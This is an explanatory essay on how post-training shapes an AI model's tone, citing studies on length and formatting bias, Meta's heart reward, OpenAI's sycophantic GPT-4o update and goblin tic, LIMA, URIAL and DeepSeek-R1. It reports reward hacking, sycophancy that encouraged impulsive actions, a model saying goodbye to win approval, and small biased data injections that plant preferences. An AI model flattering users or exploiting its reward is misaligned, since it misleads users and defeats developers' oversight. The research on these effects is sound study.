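The length formula did about as well as a reward learned from preferences. The judges were language models imitating human raters, and they may have favoured long answers. But that can't be the whole explanation, because for general questions and conversations, the longest-of-eight answers were longer than the length-trained model's and still did worse.

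Training on length therefore changed something else about the answers. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for straying from the reference model discouraged padding and repetition, so the model reached the target by being more descriptive. Without the penalty, the length-trained model's share fell to 53% for general questions and 51% for conversations. The theorem of Shapira and colleagues implies that a reward for length could also make a model more polite, if its longer answers tend to be more polite. Singhal and colleagues did not measure tone, so this is only a prediction.

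The reward models had exaggerated a fairly weak pattern in the data. Always picking the longer answer would have matched 56% to 63% of the preferences, depending on the dataset, yet the reward models' scores correlated with length at 0.55 to 0.72. The researchers then balanced the data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. This worked very well for technical questions, where the answers became shorter than the SFT model's and the judges preferred them to those from ordinary PPO 57% of the time. For conversations the correlation hardly fell, and for general questions the reward model became little better than chance. Developers have since worked so hard on this problem that some newer reward models penalise length too much.

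### A few biased comparisons

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, changed the preference data instead of the reward formula. They started with pairs of answers that contained no lists, then added a few pairs in which the preferred answer had a list and the rejected one was the same answer without it. They trained a reward model on the mixture and tested it on 200 pairs in which the two answers differed only in whether they had a list.

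Without the added pairs, the reward model scored the version with a list higher 51% of the time. This rose to 71.5% when the added pairs made up 0.14% of the data and to 77.5% at 0.7%. The full dataset had about 71,600 pairs, so 0.14% is at most about a hundred. The reward model's preference for bold type also rose, from 57.5% to 88%, when biased pairs made up 0.7% of the data.

A reward model can easily pick up such a bias because the added pairs all favor the same feature and nothing in the rest of the data contradicts them. The same could happen with a friendly opening phrase if a small group of raters liked it and the other raters rarely saw it.

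The researchers used their reward models to train versions of Llama 3 8B. DPO made lists and bold type more common with every reward model, including the one trained without biased pairs. The starting model already used a lot of both, so the reward accounts for only some of the formatting. The increase was larger with PPO and with DPO run in rounds. In both, the model keeps writing new answers for the reward model to score, so training has more chances to find what scores well. Each round of DPO also resets the reference model, which weakens the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

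Despite the paper's title, these experiments did not cover emojis. The evidence on emojis comes from comparing judges. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with emojis in about 87% of otherwise identical pairs, while people's votes showed no clear preference. As with flattery, replacing human raters with such a judge could produce more emojis than people want, though nobody tested this.

### Hearts as a reward

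Lists and bold type are only a small part of an assistant's voice. The best controlled evidence about tone comes from Meta, whose chatbot lets users attach a heart to an answer, though only about one message in a thousand gets one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which answers would get a heart.

They then trained three versions of Llama 3 70B that differed only in the weight of this reward. All three weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3. In a live test, Meta randomly assigned users to one of the versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

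| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | (baseline) | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The most visible change was in tone. Answers became more cheerful, had more exclamation marks, and were rated more positive by an automatic sentiment classifier. Their average length changed by no more than 2%, so longer answers don't explain the shift. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The absolute numbers are small, since a 28% increase takes hearts from 1,000 to about 1,280 per million answers.

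The goodbyes were unintended. People often give a heart as they leave a conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The reward model learned this pattern, and the assistants trained on it began to end conversations. Both asked only about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish. Han and colleagues suggest counting hearts only when an answer also scores well on helpfulness, but they did not try this.

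This is very clear evidence that a reward can change an assistant's tone. It is much weaker evidence that rewards created the friendly tone, because the baseline, which had no reward for hearts, was friendly too. It answered a grateful user with "No worries, take care! Have a wonderful rest of your day!" A version trained on hearts wished the user "a blessed day filled with joy, love, and positivity". All three versions shared the helpfulness reward and Llama's earlier training, and the baseline's courtesy may have come from either or both.

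### The flattering GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI made a similar change to GPT-4o, which it updated every few months. GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. For *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that engineers built many candidates for the April update and picked a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. The company then ran A/B tests, giving the new versions to some users and comparing their behaviour with everyone else's. Users preferred one candidate, which employees called HH, and were more likely to come back to it each day.

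According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback, changes to memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user) and fresher data. The feedback change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

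A made-up example shows how changing the weights can have this effect. Suppose the primary signal scores flattering answers 0.2 lower than plain ones, while the thumbs-up signal scores them 0.4 higher. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, flattering answers score 0.08 lower overall. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, they score 0.04 higher, even though the primary signal still has more weight. If 20% of the reference model's answers are flattering and β is 0.05, the optimally tuned model flatters in about 5% of its answers with the first set of weights and 36% with the second.

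OpenAI's checks before the launch mostly looked good. Its offline tests did not measure sycophancy, and the A/B tests indicated that users liked the new model. Some of the company's expert testers had doubts, but accounts of what they said differ. OpenAI writes that the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, that some worried more about the change in tone and style, and that others felt the model was slightly off. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too inclined to praise users and prolong conversations, and started a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the test results and launched the model despite the doubts.

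The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users soon complained of absurd praise. When one of them asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI later acknowledged more serious problems, such as answers that fuelled anger or encouraged impulsive actions. On Sunday night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began returning to the previous version, which took about a day.

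### How much was the thumbs-up signal to blame?

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It was more cautious in a longer post within days, calling its findings an early assessment and saying that each change may have contributed in combination with the others. It also said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a simpler conclusion from inside the company, that the training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked.

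This conclusion is plausible. Meta's experiment, which had a proper comparison, found that rewarding users' approval made a model gushier. But the version OpenAI went back to, a March update that employees called GG, had a similar problem. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. If the thumbs-up reward was new in April, as OpenAI's description implies, it cannot explain the flattery in March. That may have come from other rewards, example answers or another part of training.

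Training the April update again with everything except the thumbs-up signal would settle whether that signal caused the change in tone. OpenAI reports no such experiment in either of its posts. The incident is therefore good evidence that a change in post-training can noticeably alter a model's manner within one update, but weaker evidence that this particular reward was responsible.

The episode also shows a problem with judging a reward by user approval. OpenAI used thumbs-up ratings to help train the model and also, along with side-by-side preferences and usage, to judge its A/B tests. If people reward flattery in the moment, a model that has learned to flatter will pass such a test. The testers who disliked the new tone were using a different standard, which was better in this case.

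### Rewards written to shape tone

OpenAI then scored answers for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal in training GPT-5, released in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the average sycophancy score on a fixed set of test conversations fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's standard model. In early tests with real users, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones.

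These drops are large and in the intended direction. But GPT-5 was a new model that differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the new signal. The test also resembled the training, since both used conversations typical of real ChatGPT use and scored them for sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some users complained that GPT-5 was colder and that they had lost a friend. Perhaps penalizing flattery also removes some of the warmth that people liked, but the complaints could just as well reflect other changes in the model.

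*How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* (2025) describes how Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of Kimi K2, wrote its preferences about tone into rules. For tasks with no automatic check, such as creative writing, K2 wrote several answers, and another copy of K2 compared them in pairs using written rubrics. Moonshot had first trained K2 on preference data to make it a competent judge.

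The main rubrics favour answers that are concise, conversational and free of unwarranted praise. K2 grades its own answers, so two stricter rules are meant to stop it from raising its scores without improving the answers. An answer must not open with a compliment to the user or the question, such as "Good question!", and it must not explain why it is a good answer. Moonshot also used unpublished rubrics that its data team wrote for particular situations.

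Moonshot acknowledges that its rules discourage hedging and favour clear, single answers, so K2 may sound confident even when a question is ambiguous or subjective. Many reward models learn from their training data to penalise doubt, but Moonshot wrote the preference into its rubric, where anyone can see where the assertive tone might come from. This is hardly ever possible with a reward model trained on ratings.

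Some evidence suggests that K2 does flatter less. According to *kimi k2 personal review part 1*, a user's forum post, K2 had the lowest sycophancy score of any model on a test called Spiral-Bench, although it came only fifth overall. The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking* explains that the test consists of 30 simulated conversations with a trusting person who explores odd ideas and conspiracy theories. K2 plays that person in every conversation, even when K2 is also the model being tested.

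This result is consistent with the rubrics, but it doesn't show that they caused it. Moonshot also had models write many of K2's SFT examples and then filtered those examples for quality, which could have removed flattery before reinforcement learning began. Sycophancy tests also give conflicting results. Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic model on SycEval and the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT. A cleaner experiment would be to train K2 twice, with and without the rule about compliments, and count how many of each version's answers open with a compliment.

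In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained Qwen3.5-2B, a small chat model, on 2,400 prompts that were mostly about the model itself. Instead of using a detailed rubric, Zhong had the model choose its own reward from 0 to 9 after each answer, with no criteria. All 60 runs started from the same model but ended with very different personalities. Some of the trained models claimed human-like feelings, one spoke like a party loyalist, another wrote strings of hyphenated words, and one praised its own answers as worth full marks.

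Zhong calls this a toy project, and results from such a small model with unusual prompts may not be typical. Still, the same pretraining and example answers did not keep the voice from changing once the reward could drift. Chance differences early in a run may have grown as the model rewarded more of what it had already begun to write. K2 also judged its own answers, but it had written criteria and other rewards to keep it stable.

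### Where the goblins came from

OpenAI also wrote a reward for a particular tone, and its *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the unintended effect. ChatGPT users could choose among several personalities, including "Nerdy". In the system prompt for Nerdy, OpenAI asked for a playful, enthusiastic mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language". OpenAI also used a reward signal to encourage this personality during reinforcement learning.

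After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI looked for verbal habits that might explain this, and a safety researcher who had come across the words "goblin" and "gremlin" asked to include them. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. The company did not find this alarming, since a single "little goblin" in an answer can be charming. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) collected examples from users, including "because ovens are filthy little goblins".

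Mentions of the creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that they were concentrated in the Nerdy personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". That is about 78 times as many mentions per answer as in the rest of ChatGPT. If the word had simply become fashionable online, it should have spread more evenly.

The system prompt alone could explain the evidence so far, since a model told to be playful will use more playful words. To look for a cause in training, OpenAI used Codex, its coding assistant, to compare answers to the same tasks with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". The Nerdy reward tended to score answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. Comparing answers to the same task rules out the possibility that some tasks simply lead to both goblins and high scores. But it doesn't fully isolate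 the effect of the words, because answers containing them may also have been funnier or more informal, and the reward may have scored them higher for that.

OpenAI does not explain why the reward signal gave higher scores to responses that mentioned creatures. Mother Jones describes the signal as based on rankings by human evaluators, but OpenAI doesn't say whether people, a reward model or a written rubric produced the scores. It is therefore unclear whether the goblins reflect someone's taste or a measurement error.

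The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet mentions of goblins also became more common without it. OpenAI found that during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt, though they started much lower without it. OpenAI concludes that the habit had transferred to answers given without the prompt.

Models use the same parameters for every prompt, so an adjustment that makes goblins more likely in one setting can make them more likely in others. The formula for the optimum of preference tuning does not predict this, because it applies to each prompt separately. According to the formula, a reward that exists only under the Nerdy prompt should leave all other answers unchanged. Tone in general can spread in the same way, so a developer who rewards warmth in conversations about grief may also get warmer answers about tax.

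The habit could also spread through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data, because OpenAI reused some of the text its models produced during reinforcement learning as examples for later training. Once rewarded answers mentioned goblins, so did the examples, and a model that imitated them would use the word even more readily. When OpenAI searched the SFT data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples with goblins and gremlins. It also found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become verbal tics, while most mentions of frogs were appropriate.

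OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and goblins became less common in GPT-5.4's answers. GPT-5.5 never had that personality in ChatGPT, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did even without the Nerdy prompt. Employees noticed this when testing it in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction telling the model not to mention goblins or similar creatures unless clearly relevant. It also published a command that removes the instruction for users who liked the goblin mentions.

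Both the reward and the rest of training contributed to the habit. The audit found a reward signal that favoured exactly the words that were spreading. That signal very probably made a rare word common, although OpenAI allows that the habit may have begun before GPT-5.1. The habit also appeared in answers without the Nerdy prompt, where no such reward applied. It spread there through the model's shared parameters, and probably also through recycled answers in the SFT data, which a model can learn to imitate without any reward.

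OpenAI began training GPT-5.5 before it had found the cause, so the Nerdy reward may still have been in use alongside the recycled examples, and how much each contributed is uncertain. The company has since removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. Because it did both, a later model without goblins would not show which of the two had made them persist.

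## Can a model get an assistant's voice without a reward?

Researchers have used imitation to make models polite, self-assured and prone to writing numbered lists. The earliest of these researchers did this without retraining the model.

### A polite base model

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) came from Anthropic, which later released the assistant Claude. Two of the researchers wrote 14 fictional conversations, about 4,600 words in all, in which an assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate. When this text was placed before a user's question, a base model answered in the same manner. It also often avoided harmful behaviour, although the assistant in the conversations never refused anything. The model seems to have picked up a character from the prompt, not just phrases.

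A calculation with made-up numbers shows how a prompt can do this. Suppose 1% of the writers in a model's pretraining text are courteous experts, and they are three times as likely as other writers to give a courteous answer. Before the prompt, the odds that a courteous expert will write the next answer are 1 to 99. Five courteous answers in the prompt multiply those odds by 3⁵, or 243, which raises the probability to 71%. Fourteen raise it above 99.99%. Real models don't do this calculation explicitly, but it shows why a model that has only learned to predict text can settle into one voice.

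Askell and colleagues also made the voice permanent, with a method they call context distillation. They trained a model to make the same predictions without the prompt as the original model made with it, by minimising

KL(original model with the prompt, new model without it)

RLHF uses the same measure of distance as a penalty, but here it is the whole objective and there is no reward. Contractors comparing the two versions preferred the one with the actual prompt only about 53% of the time.

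The contractors never compared the prompted model with a plain base model, which would probably not have kept to a conversational format. We therefore can't tell from their judgements how much of the prompted model's appeal came from its tone. Askell and colleagues also doubted that prompting would be enough for a good assistant. For example, a model that imitates a helpful person may imply that it can book a flight.

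### A thousand examples

Two years later, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, trained Meta's 65-billion-parameter base model LLaMA on 1,000 example answers, with no reward model and no preference tuning. Crowdworkers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other assistants on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good in 65% of cases against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 58% against Google's Bard and 43% against GPT-4. LIMA also did better than a model trained from the same base model on 52,000 examples.

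Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which format to use with users. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis.

LIMA's researchers chose the 1,000 examples so that the questions varied widely while the answers sounded alike. They took highly rated answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, but dropped any that were short or written in the first person. They were more careful with Reddit, where witty or sarcastic comments often get more votes than informative ones. They also wrote 200 answers themselves in a uniform tone, often acknowledging the question before answering it. They therefore chose LIMA's voice as deliberately as a developer might with a reward.

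LIMA shows that a strong base model can become a competitive assistant without preference tuning. The comparison with DaVinci003 doesn't show that examples work better than RLHF, since the two assistants had different base models and different data. Raters also preferred GPT-4's answers more often than LIMA's.

### The few words that change

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for the exact places where an assistant departs from its base model. They had Llama 2 7B Chat answer 1,000 prompts, always choosing its most probable next token. At each position, they gave the base model the same preceding text and checked how highly it ranked the token the assistant had chosen.

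The base model's first choice matched the assistant's token at 77.7% of positions, and the assistant's token was among the base model's top three choices at 92.2%. The tokens it ranked lower mostly reflected style or caution, such as "Thank", "Hello", "glad", "However", "sorry" and the beginning of "Remember". When the assistant's answer named a breed of dog, the base model would have named the same breed.

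Lin and colleagues found similarly small shifts, in similar words, for two other assistants whose developers had used only SFT. This is good evidence that SFT can change the same parts of a model's manner as SFT and RLHF together. But one of the two, Vicuna, was trained on conversations with ChatGPT, which another developer had already tuned on preferences.

The percentages also understate the change in tone, because at every position the base model was given what the assistant had already written. Once an answer begins "Thank you for asking!", a base model will continue politely, and the later words count as unchanged. If a base model would open with "Thank" in one answer out of a hundred and the assistant does so in ninety, only one token has shifted, but most users get a noticeably different reply. The differences were largest near the start of answers and shrank after that.

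Lin and colleagues then tried to get the assistant's manner from base models with URIAL, a 671-word prompt made up of a system prompt and three example answers. Each example engages with the question, gives details (usually in a list), and ends with a friendly summary. GPT-4 scored the models' answers from 1 to 5 on several qualities.

| Version of Llama 2 7B | Engagement | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
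| Base model with a bare template | 3.09 | 3.05 |
| Base model with examples in a plain style | 3.23 | 3.32 |
| Base model with URIAL | 4.65 | 4.22 |
| Chat version, trained with RLHF | 4.70 | 4.10 |

Plain examples barely made the base model more engaging, while the restyled ones made it almost as engaging as the version trained with RLHF. Since GPT-4 gave the scores, some of the gain in helpfulness may reflect its bias toward this style.

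Later work found prompting less effective. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tested URIAL on MT-Bench, where a model answers a question and a follow-up, and GPT-4 scores each answer out of 10. The base version of GPT-4 with URIAL scored 7.96 on the first question but 5.04 on the follow-up. The finished GPT-4 scored 8.96 and 9.03. Most other models showed the same pattern. Part of the problem was that URIAL's examples contain no follow-up questions. When the researchers added some, Llama 3.1 8B's follow-up score rose from 5.31 to 6.44.

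Zhao and colleagues also tested which parts of the prompt matter. The written rules made hardly any difference, but a base model is evidently very sensitive to the style of the example answers. For one Mistral base model, the first-question score was 6.52 without examples and 6.99 with all three. It fell to 6.24 when the researchers paired each question with an answer to a different question of the same type, which kept the style roughly right, and to 4.13 when the answers came from other types of question and had the wrong style too.

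The same base model scored 6.61 even with no examples, as long as it always chose the most probable token and avoided repetition. It did much worse with more random sampling, while the post-trained version did well under almost any setting. So a reasonable assistant's answer was already one of the base model's most likely continuations, and post-training made the model produce such answers reliably.

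Researchers still disagree about how superficial post-training is. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) reports that surface-level changes were enough to make base models safer and less toxic, but left them clearly behind the fully trained versions on mathematics and on questions that test truthfulness. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, tried to make the hypothesis precise. They measure how much a model must be told to do a task well:

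C(task at score δ, given the model) = length of the shortest program that uses the model and scores at least δ

The program includes any prompt, training examples or new parameters. Its exact minimum size can't be computed, but the size of any program that works is an upper limit. For some tasks, a 151-kilobyte program was enough to get strong results from a pretrained model. For others, the best results needed megabytes or gigabytes before post-training and far less afterwards.

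These measurements concern abilities such as mathematics, translation and following instructions. Nobody has measured tone this way, but URIAL suggests that the number would be small, since its 671 words are only about four kilobytes. Critics of the superficial alignment hypothesis mostly point to reasoning and knowledge, where post-training clearly adds something. Their evidence does little to weaken the narrower claim that a few examples can give a model an assistant's voice.

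### ChatGPT's manner without its knowledge

In early 2023 many developers tried to catch up with ChatGPT by training open models on its answers. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested how well this works. They collected ChatGPT conversations that people had shared online, trained LLaMA models on up to 150 million tokens of them, and compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's. They used a second ChatGPT answer to the same question as an upper bound.

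| Measure of style | LLaMA before training | After 20 million tokens | After 150 million tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Adds a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Sounds authoritative, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

The copies picked up the authoritative tone almost immediately, but took longer to learn the layout. After full training, they were nearly as similar to ChatGPT as ChatGPT was to itself.

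Their knowledge did not improve. On a test of factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 20 before this training and 15 after it, while ChatGPT scored 31. Crowdworkers still rated about 70% of the best copy's answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. In one example, the copy explained a machine-learning method in the same confident, well-organised way as ChatGPT but got it completely wrong. Gudibande and colleagues conclude that raters who lack expertise or time can miss such errors, which agrees with Hosking and colleagues' findings on assertive answers.

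These copies learned everything by imitation, and RLHF influenced them only through ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained with it. A developer who didn't know a copy's history might think its confident lists came from applying RLHF to the copy itself.

### The model that RLHF did not train

A well-known mistake from 2022 shows how hard it is to infer a training method from a model's style. *Mysteries of mode collapse* (janus, 2022), a forum post originally titled "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF", described how strangely uniform the answers of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 were. When asked "are bugs real?", the model repeatedly replied that there is no one answer to this question, often giving its next token a probability above 99%. When janus changed a sentence in the middle of an answer, the model usually returned to the same ending, that individuals must decide for themselves. When asked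 for a random number up to 100, it strongly favoured 97, whereas the base model's choices were spread much more evenly.

The model had not gone through RLHF. In *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, janus reports learning this from several credible sources and asks readers to replace "RLHF" with "mystery method" throughout the original post. RLHF had seemed a natural explanation because a reward can concentrate a model's answers on whatever scores best. The observations still stand, but they are not evidence about RLHF.

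OpenAI soon identified the method, which it called FeedME, in a public guide to its models. According to a comment under the update, OpenAI had used supervised training on answers written by people and on model answers that its labellers had rated 7 out of 7. It used RLHF with PPO for the next model, text-davinci-003, which is the DaVinci003 that LIMA was compared with.

A follow-up post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, reports that text-davinci-002 was more repetitive than the RLHF models it examined, some of which gave more varied output than base models. But the original post also retells an anecdote about an OpenAI model that was trained too hard on a reward for positive sentiment and steered almost every text towards a wedding party. Repetitive output can come from training with or without RLHF, so it is weak evidence of which one was used.

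### When choosing examples acts like a reward

Human preferences still played a part in text-davinci-002, because labellers had picked many of its training examples. According to another comment under the update, OpenAI's Jan Leike said that the rated answers came from a mix of previously trained models, with very few, if any, from base models. Leike didn't specify how OpenAI had trained those models, so some may have gone through RLHF.

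Selection of this kind has nearly the same mathematics as preference tuning. If a model learns to imitate the selected answers perfectly, the probability of each answer becomes proportional to

source model's probability × chance that raters select the answer

If a model exactly matches the distribution of responses selected from a source model, its probability of giving a response is proportional to the source model's probability × the response's chance of selection. At the optimum of RLHF, the probability is proportional to the reference model's probability × exp(reward / β). The two distributions are identical if the source model is the reference model and reward / β equals the logarithm of the chance of selection.

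In the bread example, the source model answers formally 80% of the time. Suppose raters give top marks to 30% of the casual answers and 20% of the formal ones. Casual answers then make up 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.16), or about 27%, of the selected examples. RLHF would produce the same share with the reward gap of 0.2 at β = 0.5. The term "supervised" describes how a model learns from its examples and doesn't specify who chose them or why.

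People's choices also shaped LIMA's examples. Zhou and colleagues required Stack Exchange answers to have a score of at least 10, so thousands of users' votes helped select them. URIAL's connection to reward training is more direct, because Lin and colleagues modelled their examples on the manner of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which they found more engaging and polite than plain answers. They suspect that ChatGPT uses so many lists because its reward model was trained on the preferences of people who liked them. If they are right, the base models in their experiment produced lists partly because of the reward used to train ChatGPT.

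The 2021 prompt is the clearest example of a model getting an assistant's voice without a reward. Two people wrote it quickly, before they had built any tests for it, and nobody ranked or selected the model's answers. The pretraining text could not have included ChatGPT's answers, because ChatGPT did not yet exist. Askell and colleagues still had an idea of how a good assistant should sound, but they expressed it by writing the prompt, and the model answered in a polite and helpful voice.

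### A reward without examples

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese developer DeepSeek describes training a model called R1-Zero from the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base with reinforcement learning alone, using no example answers. Automatic checks scored whether the final answer was right and whether the model had marked off its reasoning from its answer as required. No reward model judged the prose.

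R1-Zero became very good at mathematics, but its writing was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of reasoning. During training it suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often, and in one solution it broke off to write that it had reached an "aha moment". DeepSeek calls this tone anthropomorphic. It is distinctive, but it lacks the order and courtesy that people associate with assistants.

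Neither check covers language or tone, so these habits have other origins. DeepSeek traces the mixing of languages to the base model, whose training text was mostly Chinese and English. The mixing may also have helped slightly, because performance dropped a little when DeepSeek later rewarded the model for keeping to one language. Writing "wait" may have helped too, if solutions in which the model stopped to check its work were more often correct. A reward for correctness can then favour a style that nobody asked for, as the theorem of Shapira and colleagues predicts.

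To make a more readable model, DeepSeek went back to the base model and trained R1 in four steps. The table gives each version's scores on two tests in which a language model judges which of two answers is better.

| Version | Latest step in training | AlpacaEval 2.0 | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on checkable answers only | 24.7 | 53.6 |
| R1 Dev1 | SFT on thousands of conversational examples | 50.1 | 77.0 |
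| R1 Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning, with a reward for keeping to one language | 55.8 | 73.2 |
| R1 Dev3 | SFT on about 800,000 examples, including writing and general questions | 62.1 | 75.6 |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning that included preference rewards | 87.6 | 92.3 |

Dev1 had been trained only on examples and R1-Zero only with rewards. The judges liked Dev1 far better, although it was worse at competition mathematics. The final step added a reward model for helpfulness and raised the AlpacaEval score by about as much as Dev1's lead over R1-Zero. DeepSeek used that reward in only the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because with longer use the model could learn to exploit flaws in the reward. Such a large gain from so short a phase suggests that matching people's idea of a good answer doesn't depend on examples alone.

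The scores reflect everything the judges liked, so they are only indirect evidence of the change in tone. The last step may also have helped less than its scores suggest. DeepSeek-V3, rather than people, chose the preferred answers used to train the reward model, using ArenaHard's own judging format. A model trained on one language model's preferences may well score higher when another language model is the judge.

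The conversational style of R1's visible reasoning has a clearer origin. R1 learned it by imitating examples whose tone DeepSeek had specified in instructions. For some of the general examples, DeepSeek told V3 to write out its thinking in short paragraphs, with a natural and engaging tone and no markdown. Human annotators then checked the results for accuracy. In one printed example, the model begins "Okay, I need to help the user write a short poem".

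Rewards still influenced R1's examples, though. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes that the first set included reasoning by R1-Zero that annotators had filtered and corrected. For the 800,000 later examples, DeepSeek had Dev2 write several solutions to each reasoning problem and kept only correct ones. By imitating these examples, the next model could learn habits that the earlier rewards had favoured.

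### How newer models inherit older voices

Developers have a good reason to train on text that other models wrote. In *SCAR*, Li, Hua and colleagues (2024) trained versions of Llama 3 8B on different answers to questions from LIMA's dataset. The version trained on the human answers won 1.9% of comparisons against a version of GPT-4. The version trained on GPT-3.5's rewrites of those answers, which kept the content but changed the style, won 3.6%, and the version trained on answers that GPT-3.5 wrote from scratch won 5.7%.

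All three lost nearly every time, but rewriting the examples in GPT-3.5's style almost doubled the wins. Li, Hua and colleagues attribute this to consistency, since GPT-3.5's writing varies less than that of many different people. Examples from the weaker Llama 2 13B Chat brought the share of wins to 6.2%, even though GPT-4 rated them less helpful than the human ones. The judge in these comparisons was also a language model, and it may have rated prose higher because it resembled its own. Either way, a developer who relies on such a test will choose model-written examples, and the new model will pick up the older model's style from them.

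A model can pick up an assistant's voice from its pretraining data without anyone intending it. DeepSeek pretrained V3-Base only on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add model-written text. But it found that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and it acknowledges that the base model may have learned from them indirectly. DeepSeek mentions only knowledge, but a model that learns to predict ChatGPT's answers also learns its tone. So even R1-Zero, which had no example answers in post-training, may have been trained on thousands of them in pretraining.

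DeepSeek reused part of V3's SFT data for R1's examples of writing and general conversation, and it then trained several smaller models to reproduce R1's abilities. A preference for lists among OpenAI's raters in 2022 could in principle have passed through ChatGPT, the web, V3-Base and R1 to a small model whose developers never collected any ratings. No one has measured how much of the tone is passed on this way.

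The best evidence that models pick up particular habits this way comes from oddities that are easy to count, such as OpenAI's goblins and the lighthouse story that Hamilton and Mimno traced to training examples. Friendly openings are much harder to trace because people write them too.

Small preferences can also build up along the chain. Suppose three generations of models each imitate the previous generation's top-rated answers, and in each generation raters give top marks to 30% of the casual answers and 20% of the formal ones. The casual share rises from 20% to 27%, then to 36% and 46%, although no model goes through reinforcement learning. If a fourth developer then copies the third model's answers without rating them, the share stays at 46%. Someone who examined only the fourth developer's methods would find no preference for casual answers, because the raters who had one worked on the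 earlier models.

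## At which stage of training does the recognisable style appear?

Some developers of open models release a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, after every stage of training. Researchers can give each checkpoint the same prompts to see when a habit appears. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists several such series. The Allen Institute for AI offers OLMo 3 7B as a base model, after SFT, after DPO and after RLVR, the final stage. Its Tülu 3 models go through the same stages but start from Meta's Llama 3.1. Hugging Face's Zephyr ends with DPO.

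On most measures researchers have tried, the largest change comes with SFT, before any training on preferences. DPO then strengthens some habits and weakens others, and RLVR usually changes little. There are exceptions, and the timing depends partly on the data a developer uses at each stage.

### Getting a fair sample from a base model

A base model given "Why didn't my bread rise?" might continue with a second question from the same baker. To get an answer, researchers have to write a prompt that makes an answer the natural continuation, and that prompt influences its style.

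Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, had three base models complete metaphors. Given the prompt "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", one of them, Llama 3.1 8B, compared time to many different things, including a rubber band and a worm. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." before the prompt, it chose a river 87% of the time, settling on one idea much as a post-trained model does. The gap between a base model and an assistant can therefore look large or small, depending on the prompt.

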